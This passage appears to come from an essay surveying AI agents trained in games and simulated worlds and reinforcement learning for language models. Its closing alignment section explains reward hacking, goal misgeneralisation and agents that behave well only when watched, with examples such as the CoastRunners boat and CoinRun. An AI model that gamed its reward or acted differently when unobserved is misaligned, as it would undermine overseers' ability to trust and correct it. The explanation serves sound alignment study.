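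Training began with recordings of people playing in ten environments. Three were research simulators, including DeepMind's Playhouse, and seven were commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3. Some people played freely and described afterwards what they had been doing. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other playing, as in DeepMind's earlier Playroom. In the paired recordings the instruction caused the action, whereas a description written afterwards may not match what the player intended.

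These recordings contained no reasoning and little conversation, so the team chose a small number of good examples and had a larger model, Gemini Pro, write thoughts and remarks to fit each moment. The team also kept non-game data in the training set, which it found crucial for preserving Gemini's existing abilities.

Reinforcement learning was the last stage of training. Each task consisted of a saved position in a game, an instruction, and a program that checked for success. The agent earned reward for completing the task or for correctly answering a question about the scene. Unlike the agents in OpenAI's Universe, it did not have to find its first reward by chance, because it could already play.

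### What Gemini and the games each contributed

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the environments it had trained on, and nearly as often as experienced human players. Time limits, some as short as three seconds, helped it in the comparison with humans, who often failed because of lag or because they weren't paying attention at the start. SIMA 2 was still weak at combat and gathering resources.

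The team also tested both agents in games it had kept out of training. Of 50 types of Minecraft task, SIMA 1 could do two (harvesting dirt and fighting a spider), while SIMA 2 could do 26. In ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, SIMA 1 managed little more than opening the map or picking up an object beside it, but SIMA 2 could find a campfire in the distance and use menus it had never seen.

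For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. They learned so fast that they no longer counted as newcomers after two or three tasks. The team warned against comparing their scores too closely with the agents' scores, because people tended to run out of time while the agents tended to explore badly.

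These results go further than XLand's, whose agents ran only in their own simulator. Minecraft and ASKA each have their own graphics, menus and rules, but SIMA 2 could play both without modification because it took instructions in ordinary language and used a keyboard and mouse. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called the result interesting in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* and said that earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded.

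It is harder to say how much varied play contributed. SIMA 1 had practised in most of the same games without a language model behind it, and very little of what it learned carried over to new ones. Gemini without the game training also did badly. On tasks from the ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. So the agent needed both the language model and the game training. But because those two figures come from the training environments, they don't show how much of SIMA 2's success in Minecraft came from what Gemini had learned from text about the game. The team chose Minecraft partly because so much has been written about it. Isolating the effect of variety would require comparing an agent that had practised in one game with an agent that had practised in ten for the same total number of hours.

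The SIMA Team concluded from the low scores that current pretraining on language and images does not produce skilled action in a world, which needs its own training. The scores do show a limit on what pretraining provides, but they are weaker evidence that untuned Gemini failed to understand the tasks. A person who knows what a campfire is can still steer badly with an unfamiliar controller, and Gemini also had to produce its commands in exactly the right format.

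SIMA 2's use of other languages is more informative about meaning. All of its game training was in English, yet it also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, and it took an axe emoji and a tree emoji to mean that it should chop down a tree. Gemini already knew how French words relate to English ones, so practice had to connect only one language with the keys and the screen. GPT-3's compass directions had followed the same order, with the relations between words first. On this evidence, acting taught SIMA 2 how to do things with words it largely understood already. (Gemini had trained on images as well as text, so the result doesn't show that text alone would have been enough.)

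### Lumine's 1,946 hours

ByteDance's paper on its agent Lumine has the same date as the SIMA 2 announcement. Lumine began as Qwen2-VL-7B, a pretrained model for text and images, and learned from recordings of a single game, Genshin Impact. It learned basic control from 1,731 hours of human play, and it also trained on 200 hours with instructions attached and 15 hours with written reasoning. The total is equivalent to 81 days of continuous play, while each of XLand's last agents had centuries. Lumine had the advantages of copying people instead of discovering everything for itself and of starting from a model that had already learned a great deal elsewhere.

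While training on the raw recordings, Lumine first learned to interact with objects, then basic fighting and menus, and finally the game's special rules and navigation. After the instruction stage, it succeeded at more than 80% of short tasks, which lasted from ten seconds to several minutes. The finished agent played through the game's roughly five-hour opening storyline at about the speed of a human player.

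Most of that storyline had appeared in the 1,731 hours, so completing it tested endurance more than generalisation. *Lumine* also reports tests on unfamiliar material. The agent travelled to a region missing from its training data and completed a one-hour mission there. Without further training, it finished a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves and the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours.

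Both games resemble Genshin Impact, and Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same studio. Even so, an agent trained in only one game could play others for hours, which makes it less certain that SIMA 2 needed ten environments. An agent that can already recognize a quest marker or a health bar may be able to apply much of what it learns in a single game to others.

### The effect of play on mathematics, science and coding

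The SIMA Team tested whether game training had made SIMA 2 worse at other tasks, because fine-tuning a model on one kind of data often makes it forget other things. Supporters of embodiment might hope for the opposite, that acting in worlds makes a model more capable in general. The team gave SIMA 2 three written tests and compared its scores with those of Gemini without the game training. The table shows each change as a percentage of Gemini's score.

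| Test | After learning from recordings | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model had answered 60% of the mathematics problems correctly, for example, the agent would have answered about 45% correctly after training on the recordings and 51% after reinforcement learning. The team calls the losses minor, which understates a drop of nearly a fifth in a science score. Other researchers, though, have found that training on actions alone can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation.

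The table is evidence against the most ambitious version of the hope. Training a pretrained model in ten varied worlds improved none of the three scores, and the losses occurred even though the team had mixed in ordinary training data to prevent them.

But the table can't show that acting caused the damage. The team did not report a control model with the same amount of extra training on, say, legal documents, and such a model might have forgotten just as much. The table also gives no margins of error, so the partial recovery in mathematics could be chance. And these tests are an odd place to look for the benefits of having a body. Moving a lot of furniture doesn't make someone better at algebra, but it may make them better at judging whether a sofa will fit through a door. The team did not include a written test of that kind.

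It also tested only one small model, which was first exposed to the games after pretraining. A model that acted in virtual worlds throughout pretraining might perform differently. A cleaner experiment would give two copies of a model equal amounts of extra training, one by playing games and the other by watching recordings of the same games, and then test both on physical reasoning. Any difference would come from acting, since both would have seen the same worlds.

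### Gemini as teacher and examiner

SIMA 2 can also practise without people. In the SIMA Team's self-improvement loop, other copies of Gemini do the work of a teacher:

1. One Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that the agent can probably manage from where it is.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. It takes marks off for unnecessary actions.
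4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task-setter can see the scores and concentrate on weak skills.

The team adjusted the scoring model's instructions until its scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos. Earlier projects needed a built-in score or a person willing to spend time training the agent, but Gemini can generate a task and score the result in any game it can receive video from.

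The team tried the loop in ASKA. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks, but after several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them. Its average score overtook that of people with hours of experience in the game. The comparison is unfair, because the agent had trained on Gemini's marking scheme and the people had not. A second experiment is more convincing, because lenient marking can't explain its result. The task-setter chose the practice tasks, and a person then directed the trained agent through a new game. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

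The loop doesn't support the claim that reward alone is enough, though. The reward is useful because Gemini has already learned from human data what "extinguish the campfire" means and what it looks like when someone has done it.

### Worlds generated on request

In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that a shortage of rich and varied environments had traditionally held back the training of general embodied agents. Its answer is to generate them with a world model, Genie 3, which it introduced in 2025. An ordinary game draws each image from a stored record of every object's position, whereas Genie 3 starts from a description or a picture and generates the scene ahead as the player moves. According to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a summary of a conference talk, Genie 3 produces 24 frames per second, stays consistent for minutes, and lets the user change the world by typing.

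The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 inside Genie 3, a world model, and called this the first preliminary example of an agent learning in such a model. SIMA 2 practised in generated cities, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It then did better on most tasks in generated countryside, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had not practised there. The tasks mainly tested navigation, and Gemini scored them, but the improvement did carry over to a rather different set of worlds.

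*Project Genie* presents this work as a step towards AGI, which, unlike Google's earlier agents for chess and Go, has to cope with the diversity of the real world. The page for Genie 4, announced in October 2026, adds that training and testing agents in more lifelike environments brings them closer to working in the physical world. This is the breadth claim again, with a learned generator instead of XLand's hand-written one. A learned generator can produce things that nobody on the project thought of, such as the inescapable holes that XLand lacked, if its training data contained something like them.

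However, Google DeepMind acknowledges on its Genie 4 page that details and objects in generated worlds can shift over time, especially in long sessions, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around a scene. An agent that shuts a gate and later finds it open could wrongly learn that shutting gates is pointless. Genie 4 also has trouble with several independent characters at once, and supports only about a minute of continuous interaction. That is enough for a short task such as walking to a mushroom, but SIMA 2's shelter took up to an hour and Lumine's storyline took five hours.

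One remedy would be to have a language model keep a record of what has happened, and Genie 4 already uses Gemini models to help keep its worlds coherent. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can do this. The models received a story in instalments and had to update a stored world to match. In the paper's opening example, a courier carries a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate, so the card must have changed hands in between, even if the story doesn't mention it.

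All eight models did worse as the researchers gave them less ready-made structure, and all were weakest on cause and effect. GLM 5.3 Flash, for example, met about 75% of the requirements for what should happen or exist in the world but only 57% of those for how events should be related. In a world maintained this way, a scene might end in a state that looks right but was reached through impossible steps.

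### General models in unfamiliar games

The strongest general models now play some games very well without a specialized agent like SIMA 2. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a collection of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by playing, much as AdA had to find hidden rules in XLand. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public and confirmed that people can solve all of them. No leading model scored above 0.5% at launch, according to R&D World.

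GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a basic setup that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in using fewer actions, because machines would need to explore more to learn the rules. Astra kept notes that resembled algebra, recording where objects were and how they affected one another, and then planned its moves in its own shorthand.

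By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%. Many smaller models were still below 10%, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at about 3%.

XLand's designers had hoped that varied play would produce agents able to learn an unfamiliar world's rules by acting in it. Models that were first trained on human text can now do this, at least in small games, and some of them need less experience than people do. This doesn't prove that pretraining alone was enough, since such models also go through a great deal of reinforcement learning. The games are also much simpler than most worlds, because nothing changes until the player acts and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

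Pokémon is a longer but less controlled test. *On getting unstuck* reports that Anthropic's Claude beat Pokémon Red after more than a year of attempts by successive models. It attributes this to gradual improvements in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, helped by some extra tools. Those tools changed along the way, and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* warns that the game is too long and expensive to serve as a rigorous benchmark.

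Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, needed much less help. Anthropic's video *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision* shows it finishing a remake of the same game from screenshots, with no maps or other game-state information. The blogger qingze, in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. In qingze's own run, Fable 5 wrote down the item name "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game had shown it. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze attributes half of the model's fluency to memorised walkthroughs. Finishing FireRed therefore shows that Fable 5 can use what it has read to play a very long game, but ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether a model can learn a new world.

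### What the models still fail to see

Vision remains a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Each question came in four similar versions, and when a model had to answer every version correctly four times to get credit, the same five averaged 86%.

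Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Longer reasoning barely helped with visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

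These models do at least as well as people overall. One person working alone was right on 91% of the original questions that passed the final checks. But people did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics, logic and language, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on images. Another test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), contains 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best of eight models solved only 66% of them with three tries at each. The SIMA Team likewise lists reliable vision in complex three-dimensional scenes among the problems it has not solved.

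This pattern gives the grounding claim some support, because the models are weakest where they rely most on perception and least on written text. But every question in Humanity's First Exam can be answered without moving, so better perception might be all the models lack. SIMA 2 still had trouble seeing after long practice at taking actions. More or better training on images might help as much as a virtual body would, and neither benchmark can distinguish these two remedies.

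## The return of learning from experience

The last stage of SIMA 2's training rewarded it for completing tasks, and most leading language models are now trained in a similar way. Since 2024, AI companies have put more and more computing power into reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics, programming and office work. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, trace the revival to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on problems with checkable answers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major recent gains in capability to this training. These gains seem to support the reward claim, although the models have already learned a great deal before they earn any reward.

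### One bug and sixteen attempts

Suppose a function should return the median of a list of numbers. It works for lists of odd length but returns 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, and it can edit and run files. Tests then check whether the repair works.

The model makes 16 separate attempts. They differ because it picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned. Suppose that four attempts pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The training program calculates an advantage for each attempt:

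A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

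This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a version of PPO without the critic. The group's average score replaces the critic's estimate of how well the agent should do. The Chinese company DeepSeek preferred GRPO because a critic is usually about as large as the language model itself and has to predict from a half-written answer whether the finished one will be right (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

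### What DeepSeek's model learned from right answers

DeepSeek began with a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and electronic books. It then trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of how to reason. A program rewarded the model for giving correct answers to mathematics problems, writing code that passed tests, and putting its reasoning between the required markers.

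R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, producing about 5.3 million answers in total. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had played nearly 100 times as many games, though some of R1-Zero's answers were tens of thousands of tokens long.

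R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Its training rewarded it for being right, not for checking. This is what the argument for reward predicts, since a simple goal led the model to develop abilities that helped to achieve it.

But Guo and colleagues also report that the model's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The model could therefore produce plausible solutions from the start, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. If a model gets a question right 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one success about 93% of the time. An agent that books a flight by chance once in 64 million attempts would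 succeed in about one such group in 4 million.

R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese, and the model was weak outside reasoning. DeepSeek built the released model, R1, by fine-tuning the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, applying reinforcement learning, and then fine-tuning it again. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, puts the second fine-tuning set at about 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table compares the two models.

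| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| American mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics contest (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider-Polyglot) | 12.2% | 53.3% |

Rewards for right answers had been enough to make the model good at mathematics and science, but not to make it do what people asked. The later stages took away some of its ability in mathematics and science. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which stage helped most, but the largest gains came in areas where R1-Zero's reward had taught it little.

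DeepSeek's method needs a reliable way to check answers. No rule can determine whether a story is good, and when DeepSeek used a neural network to score answers instead, longer training led the model to exploit the network's weaknesses. DeepSeek therefore used those scores only for the last 400 training steps. Tests of large software projects also took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek's earlier model.

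### Buying places to practise

In 2017, Shi and colleagues named defining rewards and collecting varied tasks as the two main challenges for web agents. Companies now pay suppliers to do both. According to Barber and Denain, these suppliers build working copies of Airbnb, Excel or a Bloomberg financial terminal and write tasks for each, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Each task comes with a grader, which may be a program that checks the answer or a language model that marks it against a list of criteria. A copy of Excel may have hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often has only one.

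A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A laboratory may also spend about $2,400 on computing power to train a model on each task, so buying cheaper tasks can waste more money than it saves. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Ignoring the cost of the environments themselves, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at these prices. XLand's last agents trained on 3.4 million tasks, but all were variations on a few shapes and rules.

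Like XLand's designers, the suppliers have struggled to make tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Buyers worry most that models will find ways to satisfy the grader without doing the work.

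It is less clear whether practice carries over to other kinds of task. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics problems are easy to make but improve other abilities less than some tasks do. A researcher wanted tasks that share skills. Both remarks suggest that the companies still choose tasks for particular uses and do not rely on variety alone to produce general ability.

### Yao's missing ingredient

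*The Second Half*, a 2025 essay by Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, gives the best-known explanation of why this works now. Yao wrote that reinforcement learning has three parts: the algorithm, the environment and the agent's prior knowledge. Researchers had long concentrated on the algorithm. OpenAI then tried to supply the environment, with Universe and World of Bits, but its agents never came close to solving web navigation. Yao, like Karpathy, argues that they lacked prior knowledge, which language models could provide.

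Yao's own early work shows that prior knowledge was not enough either. In 2019 he trained an agent based on GPT-2 to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not help with new ones. Yao thought people do better because they can think before they act. A player may reason that a dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that a locked chest might contain one.

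Yao therefore treats reasoning as another kind of action, one that changes nothing in the game. According to the usual theory, this should make learning harder. If one of two boxes contains $1 million, a player who picks at random wins $500,000 on average. Adding 98 empty boxes reduces that to $10,000. Useless thoughts are like the empty boxes, and there are far more than 98 of them. Yao argues that a language model has seen so many examples of thinking that it can already tell which thoughts are likely to help, though he admits he cannot fully explain why this works.

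R1-Zero fits Yao's account, since it started with knowledge from text and its reasoning grew longer as its scores rose. But Yao wrote with hindsight and did not compare the explanations in an experiment. GPT-2 was a small model, and a larger one might have done better at the text games even without reasoning first.

The algorithm matters more than Yao suggests when he says it might be the most trivial part. Guo and colleagues found that the limit on how far each update could change the model was crucial. If it was too tight, the model learned less, and if it was too loose, training could become unstable. In the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, they set this limit, ε, to 10, compared with 0.2 in the earlier PPO example. A token's probability could therefore rise to 11 times its old value before the formula stopped rewarding further increases.

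### What survives of the reward claim

The revival supports one part of the old bet, the claim that by acting and observing the results, an agent can learn things nobody has shown it. R1-Zero learned to check its work this way. Language models also train in simulated environments such as a copy of Slack, though a copy of Slack may not count as a place.

R1-Zero is the closest that a leading language model came to learning to reason from reward alone, but it was first trained on trillions of tokens of human writing, so it does not support starting from scratch. It also did not need a simulated body. Its mathematics training required only questions and a way to check the answers, so its results in mathematics do not support the claim that agents need rich worlds.

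Silver and colleagues could fairly reply that *Reward is enough* allowed agents to begin with prior knowledge. The revival is also some evidence for their conjecture that trial and error can find good behaviour in practice. But XLand and Universe were guided by a more ambitious version of the reward claim, in which reward would supply the prior knowledge as well.

### The case for moving beyond human data

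David Silver, lead author of *Reward is enough*, still thinks that AI relies too much on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, argue that AI has passed through an era of simulation and an era of human data, and is about to enter one in which agents learn mainly from their own experience.

They agree that the first era stalled. Its agents mastered closed problems with a single, precise reward but could not move on to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. Training on human text then gave models much greater breadth. In their view, it also took away the ability to discover new knowledge, which AlphaZero had shown in chess and Go. They think an agent trained to imitate people or please human judges cannot go far beyond what those people understand.

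Their remedy has four parts:

- An agent should learn over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- It should act on the world directly, through software, instruments or robots, as well as by talking to people.
- Its reward should come from the consequences of what it does.
- It should plan by predicting those consequences, and need not reason the way people do.

The third is the most important for the reward claim. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, whereas people who eat it can say whether they liked it. Someone learning Spanish could let exam results provide the reward, and someone trying to get fit could use heart rate and sleep. The user would choose the goal, and a neural network would combine suitable measurements into a single number. (They also propose adjusting that network when users are unhappy, as a way to keep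 the agent's goals in line with theirs.)

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more through practice with a program that checks proofs. Practice took it far beyond its examples, but it still relied on people for the first proofs. Silver and Sutton accept this, and want learning from experience to go beyond human data without replacing all of it.

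They also argue from history that an AI that only imitates people would be stuck with the mistakes of its own time. An AI that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained nature in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past these ideas by testing them against the world. This is a good argument for experiments but a weaker one against pretraining, because scientists also begin by reading what others have found, and a pretrained model can run experiments too.

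### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first round of venture funding in Europe. The six "cofounders" include Wojciech Czarnecki, who co-wrote the XLand paper. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company will train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

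Ineffable Intelligence resembles the old bet more than any other new project does. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, describes its plan as building agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds and discover things no human has written down. She points out that Silver, Czarnecki and two of the other recruits had worked together on AlphaStar. AlphaStar is an awkward precedent because it relied heavily on recordings of human games. In September 2026 Ineffable still had no product. Its funding shows that investors take the reward claim seriously again, but it is not evidence that the claim is true.

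Sutton's company aims to use much more modest hardware. He and Khurram Javed, his former student, left Keen Technologies in 2026 to found Oak Lab, which is based in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* says that Oak Lab's algorithms learn from each experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying it. Neither BetaKit nor The Next Web reported any funding for the company.

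Oak Lab has published one early result, which The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes. Consider a program that predicts umbrella sales from the weather and a coin toss. After each error, the standard method adjusts the weights on both, so it keeps learning from the coin toss, which is noise. Sutton's older algorithm, IDBD, gives each weight its own step size. The step size grows if successive errors push the weight in the same direction and shrinks if they push it back and forth, so the weight on the coin toss soon barely changes. In Oak Lab's tests, a new version of IDBD for neural networks found the real pattern where the standard method fitted the noise.

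This would be useful to an agent that learns from a single messy stream of events, but it is a result about one component of a far more ambitious design. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, a summary of a talk by Sutton, describes the full design, in which an agent invents its own abstractions. The agent might notice that a door is sometimes open and set itself the task of opening it. After learning how, it would learn to predict what usually happens next, and could then use "open the door" as a single step in a longer plan.

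Sutton and Javed are less hostile to human data than their reputation suggests. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Javed says that developers can do as much pretraining as they like. He objects that a model's weights stop changing once people start to use it. He grants that the programming company Cursor updates some of its models from users' behaviour, but it has to pool data from many people, because updating a network on one person's experience at a time tends to erase what it learned before. Sutton believes that separate step sizes and a steady supply of new random units can prevent this. Javed thinks a network would have to learn with these methods from the beginning, so Oak Lab cannot just add them to an existing language model.

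### A world too big to simulate

Sutton and Javed base their case on their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. The world contains many other agents, and two equally complex minds cannot hold complete models of each other. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep learning to fit the part of the world it is in.

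This counts as much against virtual worlds as against a language model that stops learning. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the world is infinitely complex and "any simulation of it is microscopic". No simulator includes what another person is thinking, or exactly how a robot's motors will wear out. Javed adds that people have to decide what goes into a simulator. To train a drone in simulation to fly by echolocation, like a bat, someone would first have to understand echolocation well enough to program it. People also had to decide what went into XLand.

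Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that several newer self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and then adjusted their systems on real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had probably built those simulators, found where they differed from real roads, and corrected them. He would rather the agent itself learn a model of the world from its own experience and correct it whenever a prediction fails. He and Sutton therefore object only to simulators that people have to build and maintain. Genie would not satisfy them either, because Google trains it and SIMA 2 cannot correct it.

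Small worlds can still be useful even if the hypothesis is right. OpenAI's robot hand learned in an imperfect simulator and still solved a real Rubik's cube. Learning from reality also happens in real time, which is why researchers turned to simulators in the first place. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an AI-designed drug would still need trials that can't be finished overnight. An agent that learned only from such trials might wait years for a single reward.

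## Alignment when goals are learned from reward in a world

An agent that learns for years from the results of its actions may become very capable yet pursue goals its designers didn't intend. The designers choose the reward, but the agent's goal is whatever training produces from it. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. The safety claim was that virtual worlds would make this problem easier. Goertzel hoped that people could teach a young agent ethics by playing with it. DeepMind hoped, more modestly, that designers could watch an agent in simulation and correct its faults before release.

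### Ethics as something to teach

In a 2002 essay, written before the virtual pets, Goertzel proposed giving an AI its values through a combination of explicit programming and teaching by experience. He also wanted those values to last, since an AGI that rewrites itself to become more intelligent might lose them. He thought some ways of organising values were more likely than others to survive repeated rewriting.

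Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, asked how people should treat early AGI systems, both for the systems' own sake and to give them good principles. They wanted an ethical agent to act on a coherent set of principles and to find examples of them in its own experience and in what it observed. On this view, a programmer can write down a rule about fairness, but the agent also has to see people treat it and one another fairly, and a virtual preschool would be a natural place for that.

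Goertzel did not think such teaching was foolproof. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee that advanced AGI would be friendly to people. They looked for ways to improve the odds, as an alternative to holding back AGI or rushing into it blindly. This was more cautious than Goertzel's 2007 essay.

Nobody has tested the idea, because Novamente's dogs never got far beyond tricks. But the main difficulty already appeared when Bob taught Fido to fetch. Fido could have learned either of two lessons from Bob's first "Good dog!", and Bob had to throw the stick near a second stick to find out which one Fido had learned.

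Suppose a teacher praises an agent whenever it shares a toy. The agent might learn to share, to do whatever pleases the teacher, or to share only when the teacher is looking. All three produce the same behaviour in every lesson the teacher sees. To tell them apart, the teacher would have to find out what the agent does when it believes nobody is watching, which is difficult.

### The boat that went round in circles

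Reward can go wrong in two main ways, and the standard example of each comes from a game. The first is specification gaming, in which the agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gave points for hitting targets, OpenAI's agent collected points by going in circles while its boat was on fire.

Suppose each target is worth 10 points and a boat that races properly hits 30 of them before the race ends, earning 300 points. A boat that can hit the same three targets every five seconds earns 300 points in 50 seconds and can keep going. The agent had learned to do what the score rewarded. The mistake was assuming that a high score meant good racing.

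Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, mentions two possible fixes: rewarding the boat for passing points along the course, or removing the targets. Either is easy once someone has watched the boat. The hide-and-seek agents' exploits were also easy to see on a screen. Specification gaming is harder to deal with when the designers cannot see what the agent is doing, or cannot tell whether its behavior is good.

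### The coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the agent learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, the running and jumping game. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random reachable places. The agent still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

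A success rate can hide this failure. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent that practised on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and then got the moved coin in 59.1% of test levels. A baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, because a runner often bumps into the coin on its way to the end. The trained agent ran straight past the coin when it had a chance to go for it, and its small advantage over the baseline may have come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

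The agent could not have learned from the training levels which goal was right, because "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same 10 points every time. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthened the behaviour that served both. Langosco and colleagues suggested that agents tend to pick up whichever goal is easier to learn, and running right is easier than recognising a coin. They also found that the network's actor had learned a direction instead of the coin, while its critic based its estimates of future reward on location.

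An agent can also come to treat a means as an end. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

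*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that nobody had set up on purpose. A DeepMind agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It earned reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, another player sometimes accompanied it and visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow this player and remember the order, which was a sensible way to avoid losing reward.

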